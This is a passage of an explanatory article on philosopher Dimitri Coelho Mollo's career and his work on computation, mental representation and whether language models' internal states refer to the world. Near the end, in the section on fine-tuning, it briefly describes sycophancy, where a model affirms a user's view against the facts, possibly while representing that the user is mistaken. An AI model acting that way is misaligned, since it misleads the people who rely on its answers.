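# Dimitri Coelho Mollo: career, philosophy of cognitive science and views on AI

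## Who is Dimitri Coelho Mollo, and where has he worked?

Dimitri Coelho Mollo is a philosopher of cognitive science and artificial intelligence at Umeå University in northern Sweden. In most of his work, he asks what computation, representation and intelligence are, in animals and in machines. Cognitive scientists use all three terms. They explain how a rat finds its way through a maze by saying that its brain computes a route from a representation of the maze, and AI researchers describe neural networks in much the same way. Both groups can run their experiments without a theory of what makes such descriptions true, so philosophers tend to be the ones who work on it. Coelho Mollo worked on it first for brains and, from about 2021, for language models too.

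A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something, such as an object or a feature of the world. Its content is what it stands for, and its vehicle is the state that carries that content. For instance, some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the animal is in one particular place. On the usual reading, the firing is the vehicle and the place is the content. Coelho Mollo writes about questions such as whether that reading is literally true or only a handy way to talk about a correlation.

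A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further, for example towards answers that people prefer. The model contains only long lists of numbers, and it is far from obvious that any of them has content in the way the rat's cells may.

His staff page, Umeå University's *Dimitri Coelho Mollo*, also lists the ethics of AI, the philosophy of biology and the philosophy of climate science among his interests. His publications for 2026 include a co-written article in the journal *Forest Policy and Economics*.

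### London and Berlin

Coelho Mollo received his doctorate in 2017, jointly from King's College London and Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, with a dissertation titled *Deflating Representation: Computation, Structure, and Content*. He had sketched the idea behind that title in *Mechanism, Computational Structure and Representation in Cognitive Science*, an abstract for a conference in Pisa in October 2015. There he combined a mechanistic account of physical computation with the view that representations share a structure with what they represent, which makes content more modest than philosophers had taken it to be.

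He spent several years on the difficulties of the shared-structure view. *Talks and Public Engagement*, his own list of appearances up to 2023, begins with a September 2014 talk in L'Aquila on how a representation based on shared structure could be in error. In June 2015 he spoke in Helsinki on "liberality", the worry that shared structure is so easy to find that a representation would stand for far too many things at once. In July he spoke in Tartu on whether content causes anything. He continued to work on the shared-structure view after his doctorate, with talks in Rijeka and Cologne in 2018.

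In March 2019 he became a postdoctoral researcher at Science of Intelligence (SCIoI) in Berlin. SCIoI is a Cluster of Excellence, a type of research consortium funded with public money that German universities compete for. Its members come from fields that rarely share methods, and they look for principles of intelligence that apply to animals, people and machines.

The group's members disagree about what intelligence is, so a philosopher has an obvious job there. According to SCIoI's *Dimitri Coelho Mollo*, his research drew on philosophy, cognitive science, AI, comparative psychology and ethology (the study of animal behaviour). He examined concepts used to explain intelligence, including representation, computation and embodiment (the body's role in thought). He also asked what intelligent behaviour requires, both inside a creature or machine and in its surroundings.

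Besides the cluster, Coelho Mollo was affiliated with Humboldt's institute of philosophy and the Berlin School of Mind and Brain, according to his 2021 paper in *Synthese*, *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*. A profile on the publisher Frontiers' research network, *Dimitri Coelho Mollo*, also lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at the School.

During these years, the subject of his talks shifted from representation to intelligence. In November 2019 he spoke in Bochum on a "teleocomputational" view of representation. By October 2020 he was looking for a "mark of intelligence", and in March 2021 he spoke on unifying the sciences of intelligence at a workshop he had helped to organise, hosted by the cluster and a Berlin centre for the study of human abilities. He continued to publish on computation and representation, with papers in *Philosophy of Science*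 in 2019, *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* and *Synthese* in 2021, and *Mind & Language* in 2022. He also organised three workshops on the philosophy of mind and ethics for the Max Planck School of Cognition in Leipzig.

### Umeå and TAIGA

Coelho Mollo moved to Umeå University in April 2022 as an assistant professor focusing on the philosophy of AI. He is now associate professor in the Department of Historical, Philosophical and Religious Studies. He was probably promoted after January 2025, when the university still listed him as assistant professor. His title on the Swedish version of the university's page *Dimitri Coelho Mollo* is *universitetslektor*, which in Sweden is ordinarily a permanent job that combines research with teaching, one step below full professor.

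For a while he kept a formal tie to Berlin. As an assistant professor, he described himself on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, as an external principal investigator of the cluster, meaning a project leader whose main job is elsewhere. SCIoI now lists him as an alumnus and former postdoctoral researcher and mentions no outside role, so the appointment has most likely ended.

Coelho Mollo also has a position at Umeå's Centre for Transdisciplinary AI (TAIGA). Umeå University's *TAIGA* describes the centre as a cross-faculty body that provides venues, activities and support for people who research or teach AI, under the motto "AI for The Good of All". It opened with a conference in October 2022, half a year after Coelho Mollo arrived. Its director at the time, AI professor Frank Dignum, presented the mix of disciplines as the centre's main purpose in the university's press release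 *AI for Good?*. TAIGA divides its research into focus areas, ranging from health and art to education and law, each with a coordinator.

Coelho Mollo has coordinated the research area "Understanding (and explaining) AI" at Umeå University. According to the university's *Understanding (and explaining) AI*, the area starts from the premise that present systems are powerful but as opaque to the researchers who build them as to everyone else, which makes them hard to design, regulate and use well. Computer scientists usually respond by building tools that explain a system's outputs. The Umeå group approaches the problem through the philosophy of science and social epistemology, which studies how people come to know things through one another. Philosophers in these fields have long asked what it takes for a scientist to understand a phenomenon and for a layperson to understand the science. The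 group expects the answers to apply to AI as well.

The area had around thirty associates in January 2025, including research engineers, doctoral students, and people from sport science, business administration and choreography.

### The people he writes with

Coelho Mollo does much of his work on AI with others. His most frequent collaborator on language models is Raphaël Millière, a philosopher who was at Macquarie University in Australia and has since moved to Oxford, according to his affiliation in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026). Cameron Buckner, Millière's co-author on that work, gave a lecture in Berlin in October 2021 that Coelho Mollo organised. Coelho Mollo and Millière's best-known joint paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, defends the idea that a language model's internal states can refer to things in the world. They tried out the material in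 Barcelona and Paris in the autumn of 2022, circulated the paper as a preprint in 2023, and published it in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in 2026.

The two had already worked together in 2021, when they joined Charles Rathkopf and Catherine Stinson to write a test of how language models handle conceptual combinations, that is, how the meanings of concepts change when they are put together. The test became part of the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, a large collection of tasks to which hundreds of researchers contributed. It is a small item in a long list of publications, but it involved Coelho Mollo in the practical side of AI evaluation before ChatGPT made the subject fashionable. He and Rathkopf later prepared a talk for a Canadian congress in May 2023 on inferring a model's cognitive capacities from its benchmark scores.

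Coelho Mollo works on the older subject, cognitive representation, with Alfredo Vernazzani of Ruhr-Universität Bochum. Philosophers usually say that a representation has a format as well as a vehicle and a content. For example, a sentence and a map can both represent a church as north of a river, but they do so in different formats. In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) try to explain format for mental states, where it can't be identified just by looking. They have worked together since at least October 2020, when they gave an online talk on the same theme. Umeå University's *Publications in philosophy* also lists their chapter *Frames of discovery and the formats of cognitive representation*, in a 2026 Routledge volume.

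His co-authors at Umeå have drawn him towards ethics. He wrote an article on chatbots for the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* with Jan-Willem van der Rijt and Bram Vaassen. In 2025, he and six others published a critique of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning that rewards outputs human raters prefer. Adam Dahlgren Lindström, a postdoctoral fellow associated with the TAIGA group, led the team. He and Coelho Mollo had also worked on a 2023 framework for describing disputes about fairness in AI, as part of a much larger team that included the computer scientists Andrea Aler Tubella and Virginia Dignum.

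### "How Words Mean"

Coelho Mollo's current group project is "How Words Mean: lessons from large language models", which runs from 2026 to 2029. Jessica Pepp leads it, and Vaassen's PhilPeople profile lists the other members as Coelho Mollo, Vaassen himself and Pär Sundström. The subtitle suggests that the project will use language models to learn about how words mean, whereas philosophers have mostly started with a theory of meaning and asked whether the models satisfy it.

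Pepp is a philosopher of language and mind who works on reference, the relation between a word or thought and the thing it picks out. She previously led a project on the philosophy of language in the information age, funded by the Swedish Research Council. Her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* suggests where the new project might begin. It contrasts two approaches to linguistic meaning. On a subjectivist approach, what words mean depends on what their users believe and intend. On a consumerist approach, words take their meaning from the language in use, whatever the users have in mind. Pepp holds that human language has meaning in both ways and that a language model's output has it only in the consumerist way. She thinks people who call the model's meaning an illusion have assumed that the subjectivist approach fully explains meaning.

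Pepp's argument about models differs from the one Coelho Mollo made with Millière. It relies on a public language whose words have meanings before any model produces them. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether states inside the model can be about the world without borrowing their meaning from human interpreters. The two positions are compatible, but neither implies the other. For example, a model's sentences could be meaningful in Pepp's consumerist sense even if nothing inside the model represented anything. It is not yet clear how far the project's members will try to join the two accounts.

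### Public work

Coelho Mollo has put a fair amount of effort into explaining all this to people outside philosophy, mostly by discussing the word "intelligence". On 17 April 2021 he gave a TEDx talk at Humboldt titled "Getting Serious about the 'I' in AI". He was a founding member of the cluster's podcast, *Punching Cards*, and of CollActive Materials, a science communication project funded by the Berlin University Alliance. In August 2022 Joe Daly interviewed him for the "New voices in AI" series at AIhub, a website about AI research.

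He also speaks publicly in Italian and Portuguese. In October 2020 he spoke in Portuguese about his search for a mark of intelligence, at a conference of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. That December he took part in an interview and public discussion in Italian on philosophy between neuroscience and AI, at the University of Bologna's Collegio Superiore. In July 2022 he gave an introduction to the philosophy of AI in Portuguese for the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Belo Horizonte.

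He was also invited to events more closely tied to policy. In 2021 he took part in an AI event in Berlin run by the German research ministry and the country's computing society, and he spoke on complexity in AI at a summer academy in Bonn on AI and international politics. In February 2023 he and Aler Tubella ran a workshop at Umeå on separating the reality of AI from the hype. That April he spoke about intelligence in a seminar series on AI in society at the University of Gothenburg. He proposed a single working definition of intelligence that would apply to humans, other animals and artificial systems. He also argued that AI researchers work with several different notions of intelligence, which they may need to reconcile for the field to progress.

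## How does he explain computation and mental representation?

Philosophers of cognitive science have usually explained computation as the manipulation of representations. On this view, a pocket calculator computes because its internal states stand for numbers and it transforms them in ways that respect arithmetic. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". The view is attractive because few things represent, so it implies that few things compute. Without such a restriction, one could say that a rock or a bucket of water computes something, since almost every physical process follows some regular pattern. Philosophers call that result pancomputationalism, and if it were true, it would be uninformative to say that the brain computes.

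Coelho Mollo defines computation without mentioning meaning, then uses it to help explain representation. In *Mechanism, Computational Structure and Representation in Cognitive Science*, he argued that mental representation was a poor foundation for a theory of computation because philosophers had worked on it for forty years without finding a satisfactory theory.

In the same abstract, from his doctoral years, he treats a representation as a computational structure that guides behaviour and shares its pattern of relations with things in the world, much as the distances between dots on a map match the distances between towns. Critics consider it a serious defect that one structure can match many different things in this way. Coelho Mollo thought he could accept this, because it is mainly the computational structure that explains behaviour. On his "deflated" understanding, content is little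 more than that structure as an organism uses it in a particular task.

### Computation without meaning

For this plan, he needed an account of computation that did not already rely on meaning, so he adapted one from Gualtiero Piccinini and Marcin Miłkowski.

A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. Some mechanisms also have a teleological function, which means they are for something. A heart is for pumping blood, so it malfunctions if it pumps at random. The water cycle is also a mechanism, but it isn't for anything, so it can't malfunction. On the teleomechanistic view, a physical system computes when it is a mechanism with the teleological function of transforming its states according to a rule. The rule must also be medium-independent, which means it depends only on how the states can vary, not on what they are made of. The states could be voltages,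 for example, or beer tins that are either present or absent.

In 2013 Sabrina Haimovici objected that this combination is unstable, because mechanistic explanations describe physical parts and computational explanations leave them out. An explanation that includes the parts no longer covers other machines that perform the same computation, but without them it no longer looks mechanistic. Piccinini replied that a mechanistic explanation needs only the relevant detail, and that very little detail is relevant to computation.

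Coelho Mollo argued in 2018 that this reply makes "mechanistic" an empty label. Even the most abstract description of a laptop implies that some physical arrangement can do what a processor does. If so weak a constraint were enough, nearly every explanation in science would be mechanistic. He preferred to separate what a system computes from how it physically computes it. The same functional description can apply to a valve computer and a transistor computer that both add, but explaining how each one adds requires a mechanistic description of its valves or transistors. This removes the dilemma but concedes part of Haimovici's point, because the functional description is no longer mechanistic in its own right.

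### One gate, two logical functions

Defenders of the usual view have a good argument against any definition that omits meaning. Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak developed it, and Coelho Mollo discusses Sprevak's version, which concerns a simple electronic gate with two inputs. Its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means "true" | If high means "false" |
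|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| high, low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| low, high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

The gate can be read as either an AND gate or an OR gate, and nothing about the voltages themselves makes one reading more correct than the other. Sprevak concludes that only the meaning of the voltages can determine what the gate computes.

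Coelho Mollo's answer builds on one by Joe Dewhurst, who holds that the gate performs a single computation, the voltage pattern in the first two columns, and that AND and OR are two logical descriptions of that pattern. But Dewhurst identifies the computation with the exact physical pattern, so two gates with slightly different voltages never compute the same thing. Coelho Mollo objects that it would be odd to say that a gate that ignores inputs between 4 and 5 volts performs a different computation from one that ignores inputs between 5 and 6 volts.

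He therefore looks at how a device groups its inputs. Both gates sort voltages into two classes, treat all voltages within a class alike, and map input classes to output classes in the same way. So they perform the same computation, and a hydraulic gate with the same pattern would perform it too. A device with three stable states would not perform it, even if engineers could use it for the same logical function. On this account, Sprevak's gate performs a determinate computation. Whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate is a further question, and the answer may well depend on meaning or context.

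Shagrir has objected that this separates the identity of a computation from the explanations in which scientists use it. For example, neuroscientists say that a locust can escape an approaching object in time because one of its visual neurons multiplies. Multiplication is a mathematical function, so for Coelho Mollo it isn't what identifies the neuron's computation. He could reasonably reply that the neuron's pattern of state changes explains how it can multiply. But then much of what scientists call computational explanation is, strictly speaking, not about computation. This is awkward for Coelho Mollo because he criticises rival theories for departing from scientific practice.

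Critics have also suspected that sorting voltages into classes is circular, since one may be able to group them correctly only if one already knows which logical function to look for. Coelho Mollo answers that the system's teleological function determines which differences matter. His answer therefore depends heavily on whether physical systems really have such functions.

### Can anything have the function of computing?

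In *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?* (2019), Coelho Mollo raises a puzzle for views like his own, which hold that computing systems have the function of computing. The leading theories of teleological function refer to what a part causes. On one theory, hearts are for pumping because past hearts pumped, which is why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. On another, they are for pumping because pumping contributes to an organism's goals, such as survival. What a heart causes depends on what it is made of, but computation is supposed to be medium-independent, meaning that systems made of different materials can perform the same computation. It is therefore unclear how anything could acquire the function of computing.

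He rejects three simple solutions. The first is to say that any system with the function of transforming physical quantities in a regular way computes, but then thermometers and cell membranes compute. The second is to tie each function to a particular material, but then silicon and neurons could never perform the same computation. The third is to drop teleological functions altogether, but then a computer's calculations would have no special status compared with the heat it gives off, and it would be hard to say what counts as a wrong calculation.

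For designed computers, his solution is to appeal to the engineers' intentions, which help to give the machine its function. Engineers start from a blueprint of logic gates and memory, then choose materials that can implement it, so what they intend the machine to do is already medium-independent.

No one designed brains, so to explain their functions he relies on functionalism, the view that a system has a mind because of the abstract pattern of causes and effects among its parts, whatever they are made of. He borrows a term from David Chalmers, who calls a property "organisationally invariant" if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. If cognition is organisationally invariant, a brain made from another material but with the same pattern would contribute to survival in the same way, so the material would be irrelevant to the function. Digestion is different, because a stomach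 has to break down actual food. Coelho Mollo concludes that digestive systems have functions but do not compute.

He accepts that his account of biological computation depends on functionalism being correct, and he finds this reassuring because he considers functionalism the best framework available, though readers who doubt it will not be reassured. He also seems to understate an exception to his argument. He allows that a change of material might alter a brain's speed or size, and that this could sometimes affect survival. Speed matters a great deal to an animal that has to escape a predator. He would probably reply that selection then favours a certain computation performed fast enough, which still leaves the material open. But this is a weaker claim than that the material makes no difference to selection.

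Other critics object to medium-independence itself. They argue that on a loose reading too many things count as computing, and that on a strict reading the brain may not.

### Does computation depend on the observer?

Some philosophers prefer to explain computation without objective functions. According to Dewhurst, a system computes only relative to an explanatory perspective, that is, when treating it as computing helps someone's explanation. Paul Schweizer holds that no physical system computes independently of observers, who impose computation on it as a useful description.

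In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo first tries to improve perspectivalism. He calls a perspective "thin" if it reflects only the interests of one or a few people. From a thin perspective, he could treat his lamp as computing the identity function, whose output equals its input, just to illustrate a point. A "thick" perspective includes the methods, aims and standards of a scientific community. By those standards, calling the lamp a computer would have to teach us something, and it doesn't. Thick perspectives therefore avoid pancomputationalism. They also leave room for miscomputation, where a system computes something other than what it is supposed to.

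But he asks whether the functions that scientists find from a thick perspective would exist without it. If they would, perspectivalism is just the teleomechanistic view. If there is only causal structure, and functions are just a convenient way of talking, perspectivalism is the same as Chalmers's theory, on which nothing can really miscompute. The remaining option is that computation exists only for observers, but then it can't be what makes observers possible, and we could dismiss the computational theory of cognition without looking at any evidence. Coelho Mollo considers this a bad way to reject an empirical hypothesis. He adds that if computation is part of the best explanation of how organisms behave, we should provisionally accept that it is real.

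Coelho Mollo more or less admits that none of this refutes his opponents. Dewhurst and Schweizer both accept that their views exclude a computational theory of cognition, and both doubt whether nature contains purposes at all. He replies that biologists use teleological functions fruitfully and that philosophers have plausible theories of them, so sceptics have the burden of proof. This reply gives only modest support to the assumption that nature contains purposes, on which his whole account depends.

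### From computation to representation

In 2021 Coelho Mollo argued that theories of representation should start from this account of computation. He had two kinds of theory in mind. The first is teleosemantics, which explains what a state represents by the function it has acquired through selection or learning, and which he and Millière later applied to language models. Its best-known difficulty is determining what a toad's brain state represents when the toad snaps at a small dark moving spot, which in its habitat is usually an edible insect. Snapping at spots, insects or food would have helped the toad's ancestors equally, so selection alone can't determine which of these the state represents. The second is the shared-structure theory from his doctoral work, which implies that too many things are representations and that they represent too much.

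He claimed six advantages for starting with computation:

1. Computation is easier than representation to explain in the terms of natural science. Alan Turing's mathematical theory already linked it to machines, whereas it is hard to see how a physical state can be about something. Coelho Mollo calls this consideration suggestive but far from decisive.
2. It helps to explain how representations cause behaviour. A state acts through its physical properties, and a theory of computation connects these to the rules that the system follows.
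3. It reduces the number of candidates. If only computational states can represent, then the states of blood vessels in the brain do not represent anything. As far as anyone knows, they support the brain's computing much as a fan supports a laptop's.
4. It avoids the standard objections to teleosemantics. Selection may be too blunt to distinguish "insect" from "food", but a theory of computation only has to say which inputs lead to which outputs.
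5. It copes better with the brain's complexity. Rosa Cao has pointed out that most neurons are many steps away from both the senses and the muscles. If selection fixed their content, they would represent something like "the previous neuron is active", which explains very little. It is more informative to say which step each of them performs in a long computation.
6. It separates two kinds of error. An animal in an unfamiliar environment may compute correctly and still misrepresent what is in front of it. Another may go wrong because its brain has miscomputed.

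The third and fifth advantages seem the most substantial, because they give a theory of representation a basis that doesn't depend on content. The fourth is less impressive than it sounds. The toad problem disappears for computation, which doesn't have to specify what the toad's state is about, but a theory of representation still has to. Coelho Mollo himself says that computational constraints alone can't determine content. He leaves open whether to repair the existing theories or build a new one, in which functions determine what a system computes but not what its states represent.

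### Deflationary realism

In *Deflationary Realism* (preprint 2020, published 2022), he takes a different approach and asks what scientists are doing when they describe the brain as containing representations at all.

A robust realist takes such descriptions literally, while anti-realists deny that anything in the brain corresponds to them. Several kinds of deflationism fall between these positions. According to *Defending Representation Realism* (2021), some deflationists hold that representational theories can explain behaviour even if no structure in the brain really plays a representational role, and many deny that there is objective content. Frances Egan is a leading defender of deflationism. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), in the BJPS Review of Books, presents deflationism as an alternative to realism and to fictionalism, the view that representations are useful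 fictions. Coelho Mollo defended a view close to Egan's in 2020.

Deflationary realism starts from public representations, such as maps and sentences, and how we explain what people do with them. For instance, we say that a visitor found the station because she consulted an accurate map. According to Coelho Mollo, cognitive scientists extend this explanatory model to the brain, and they are entitled to do so because they want to explain the same sort of thing in both cases. The model doesn't fit the brain exactly, and he calls the mismatches idealisations. Similarly, physicists can learn about a real slope by treating it as frictionless, without believing that it has no friction.

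The rat's place cells can illustrate his view, though the example is not his. A robust realist would say that their firing stands for a location just as a cross on a map does, while an anti-realist would say that it only correlates with the location. On Coelho Mollo's view, describing the cells as representing a location captures something real about how the rat finds its way, but we should not expect everything true of the cross to be true of the cells. The cross has a fairly definite meaning because people agreed on one. If we demand equally definite content from the cells, we may be asking for something that belongs only to the map we are using as a model.

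This makes the toad problem somewhat less serious, but it invites an objection from philosophers who also emphasise idealisation. Kirchhoff argues in the introduction to *The Idealized Mind* (2025) that models of the mind contain idealised terms that correspond to nothing in reality, and that this is compatible with scientific realism. If "representation" is one of those terms, we can be realists about cognitive science without being realists about representations. Mazviita Chirimuuta, who has written on idealisation in neuroscience, prefers to stay neutral about whether representations exist.

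*From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism*, a philosophy blog post that cites Coelho Mollo's paper, replies to Chirimuuta. It argues that although models never fit reality perfectly, representational ones seem to capture central features of how cognition works, which is a good reason to be cautiously realist about representations. The reply is persuasive if one can say which features the models get right. Coelho Mollo's earlier work suggests that computational structure is one of them, but an opponent could accept this and still ask why we should call that structure representation.

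### Formats

His work with Vernazzani applies the same approach to the format of representations. Philosophers usually sort mental formats by comparing them with public examples such as sentences and maps. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani want an account that doesn't rely on intuitions about such examples.

Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo argue that a vehicle's format depends on its computational profile, the constraints that determine which computational transformations it can undergo. The sentence and the map that both place a church north of a river illustrate this. In a sentence-like format, a system could swap the two nouns and leave everything else unchanged. In a map-like format, it couldn't move the church without also changing the church's distance from every other landmark. Format therefore doesn't depend on what the vehicle looks like or consists of. There is no reason to expect only two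 or three such profiles, so the brain may use many formats, including some with no public counterpart. The account might allow too many formats, though. If every small difference in profile made a new format, the notion would no longer help to group similar cases.

The blog post *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, which has the same theme and almost the same title as their 2026 chapter, explains why comparing cognitive representations with public ones can mislead. People use public representations mainly to communicate, and someone has to interpret them. A cognitive representation works within a single agent, where other parts of the system respond to it mechanically. It gets its content from natural relations, including information and teleological function.

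One of the post's two case studies is a dispute that began in the late 1980s. Fodor had proposed that people think in an internal language, with symbols that combine as words do. Researchers working on neural networks challenged this picture, and the two sides argued about whether a network could combine simple contents into complex ones. Someone who takes sentences as the model will look for separate parts of the network that behave like words. Someone using the computational account of formats would ask which transformations the network's states can undergo, and might find that the network combines contents in a way that no written language does.

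## Can a language model's internal states refer to the world?

In "The Vector Grounding Problem", Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states inside a language model are about things in the world, such as dogs, uranium or elections, regardless of how people interpret its output. They posted the preprint in April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. On the Brains Blog, they recall that philosophers had published very little on language models by then, and that the paper remained a preprint for longer than they had planned. They revised it in June 2025, with a reply to one critic, and published the final version on 27 February 2026. Some of their critics were therefore responding to the 2023 text.

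### The Chinese dictionary

The problem goes back to a thought experiment that Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Suppose a system knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters it looks up leads only to more strings, and nothing in the dictionary connects the character for "horse" to actual horses.

Harnad thought that the symbols in classical AI programs get their meaning only from the people who interpret them, because the programs manipulate symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. The symbol grounding problem is how a machine's symbols could have meaning that doesn't come from human interpreters. John Searle's better-known Chinese Room argument is about understanding rather than meaning.

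Language models work differently from those programs. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. Training adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well, and tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vector for "dog" is therefore less arbitrary than a symbol, but similarity is still a relation between vectors. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would plausibly still predict the next token well. So good prediction, and the orderly vectors that make it possible, can't be enough to connect a model to the world.

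### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use the word "grounding" for several different relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five of them.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor representations, such as a stored image of a dog |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | The meaning that two speakers settle on in a conversation |
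| Epistemic | Information about dogs in a knowledge base |

They consider only referential grounding essential, because the other four connect representations to other representations. A stored image has to be an image of something, and the entries in a knowledge base need meaning as much as the words linked to them do. Two speakers can agree on what they mean only if their thoughts already have content. The authors allow a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license.

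### Two conditions for reference

To say what referential grounding requires, they turn to teleosemantics. On their version, a state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about that thing because of a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. Evolution or learning selected the state because it carried that information, so that carrying it is the state's function.

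The system must also use the information. The first condition alone would be too weak, since every effect carries information about its cause. It also can't account for error. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and certain optical illusions make them fire where there is no edge. We can call this a mistake only because the cells' function is to detect edges.

This is fairly orthodox teleosemantics, although Coelho Mollo had argued in 2021 that theories of representation should start from computation. He and Millière say they deliberately relied on mainstream theories. They also set aside the toad problem. They consider the demand for perfectly determinate content misguided, in keeping with Coelho Mollo's deflationary realism.

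Language models meet the first condition fairly easily. People wrote the training text, and what they wrote reflects what they encountered in the world. The model's connection to the world is therefore indirect, but so are many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain of communication. They deny that this makes its meaning borrowed in the sense that worried Harnad. The chain explains how the model's states came to have content, but they now have that content without anyone needing to interpret them.

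The second condition is harder to meet because developers train a model to predict tokens, and a prediction succeeds if it matches more text. The authors call predicting tokens the model's proximate function. They argue that its states can also acquire an ultimate function, which is what the model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

### Fine-tuning for accuracy

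Their main argument appeals to fine-tuning. In their simple case, judges compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the more truthful one. Direct preference optimisation then makes the preferred answers more likely and the others less likely. RLHF does much the same with an extra step, in which developers train a second model to predict the judges' preferences and use its scores as rewards. Either way, training retains the internal states that help to produce true answers, and retains them because they carry information about the facts. This gives those states a function that they can fail to perform. A chatbot's making something up is therefore no evidence that its states lack content, because they may have content and misrepresent the facts.

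The example assumes judges who know the truth, whereas real raters reward what they believe. Cojocariu (2026) stresses this point in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, which appeared in May 2026 in an issue of a Romanian philosophy journal dated 2023. He points out that the model receives only a score from a rater. The rater has compared a text with her own beliefs, and training makes the model more likely to produce text that satisfies people like her. Her beliefs may be grounded in the world, but he thinks that training does not pass this grounding on to the model.

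To test the argument, suppose that most raters wrongly believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Training will then favour states that track the raters' opinion over states that track the truth. On questions that the raters get right, both kinds of state do equally well. So approval always explains why a state persisted, but truth explains it only when the raters are right. This is the same problem as in the toad example, where dark spots play the role of approval.

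Defenders of teleosemantics typically reply that snapping at spots helped toads only because the spots were usually food, so food belongs in the explanation. Similarly, if raters look things up before they judge, answers win approval because they are true. The reply is much weaker if raters go by how plausible an answer sounds. Whether fine-tuning gives a state the function of tracking facts therefore depends on how raters judge answers, which presumably varies between developers and subjects. The authors accept part of this, since they limit their claim to domains where fine-tuning has emphasised accuracy.

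There is some evidence that a model's answers can win approval without being true. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to affirm a user's stance even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment. If fine-tuning selects for approval, one would expect it to produce sycophancy. But something in a sycophantic model may still track the facts, because the model could represent that a user is mistaken and agree anyway.

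Even if training selects for approval, a state with the function of tracking people's opinions would refer to something outside language, because those opinions are part of the world. The model would therefore be in a different position from the system with the Chinese dictionary, although the state would refer to people's opinions rather than to the Great Wall. The argument supports the claim that fine-tuned models have content more strongly than the claim that they have the content we would naturally ascribe to them.

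### Prediction alone, and a board game

More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text prediction can sometimes be enough for reference, without fine-tuning. There are far more descriptions than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently if it infers the situation behind the descriptions than if it memorises them. Training therefore favours states that track that situation, at least where the text is regular enough.

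Their best evidence comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues described Othello-GPT, a small model they had trained only to predict the next move in transcripts of games, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The transcripts list moves but not who currently holds each square, which one has to know to tell which moves are legal. The researchers found that the model's internal states encoded the current position.

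Neel Nanda and colleagues then examined how it did so. They found directions in the model's activations that marked a square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. To test whether the model used this information, they altered the activations so that one of the opponent's discs counted as the player's. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the board, because they emerged in training by helping the model predict legal moves.

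The intervention is good evidence that the model uses the encoding, which a correlation alone would not have shown. But Othello is about as favourable a case as one could choose, because the moves and the rules together determine the position. Text about an election can be false, so it doesn't determine who won. The board also may not count as part of the world, since a game recorded only as a list of moves needs no physical board. The authors acknowledge that games are special because they have fixed pieces and explicit rules, and that ordinary language models presumably acquire such states only in limited domains.

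They also suggest that a prompt can briefly give a model a task that involves the world. For example, if a user gives a model a few colour words paired with numerical colour values and asks it to continue, the model may, in their view, temporarily adopt a standard of success that depends on what the colours are like. This is the most speculative part of the paper, since the prompt does not change the model in any lasting way.

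### Images, bodies and identical models

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model doesn't need a camera or a robot body for its internal states to refer to the world, since a model trained only on text can meet both conditions for reference. They also argue that neither a camera nor a body is sufficient.

Their example for images is CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They doubt that it achieves reference, because its training rewards only correct matches. This seems a little harsh, because if predicting text can favour states that track the situation behind the text, matching huge numbers of photographs with captions might favour states that track the things in the photographs.

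The effect of giving a model a robot body is clearer. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. The robot's successes and failures never change the model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states represent. RT-2's developers instead trained the model itself to turn images and instructions into a robot's actions. Such training can select states because they help the robot succeed in the physical world, and the authors accept that it could strengthen a model's grounding.

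Because this account makes reference depend on history, an untrained model whose random starting values happened to match those of a fully trained one would not refer to anything, even though the trained one would and both would give the same answers. Inspecting the models or their behaviour therefore could not settle whether they refer. The authors accept this odd consequence. They could add that history explains why the trained model gives true answers, since training retained its states because they carried information, while the untrained model gives true answers by luck.

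The claim is also modest, since Coelho Mollo and Millière do not argue that language models understand language, have minds or are conscious. A system can represent something without understanding it, as cells that detect edges do. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their blog post, asked in a comment how a language model differs from an industrial controller, which engineers also tune until its internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could probably allow that some controllers have very simple representations, because their view requires so little for something to count as a representation. That would make their conclusion easier to accept but less striking.

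### Does some grounding have to be direct?

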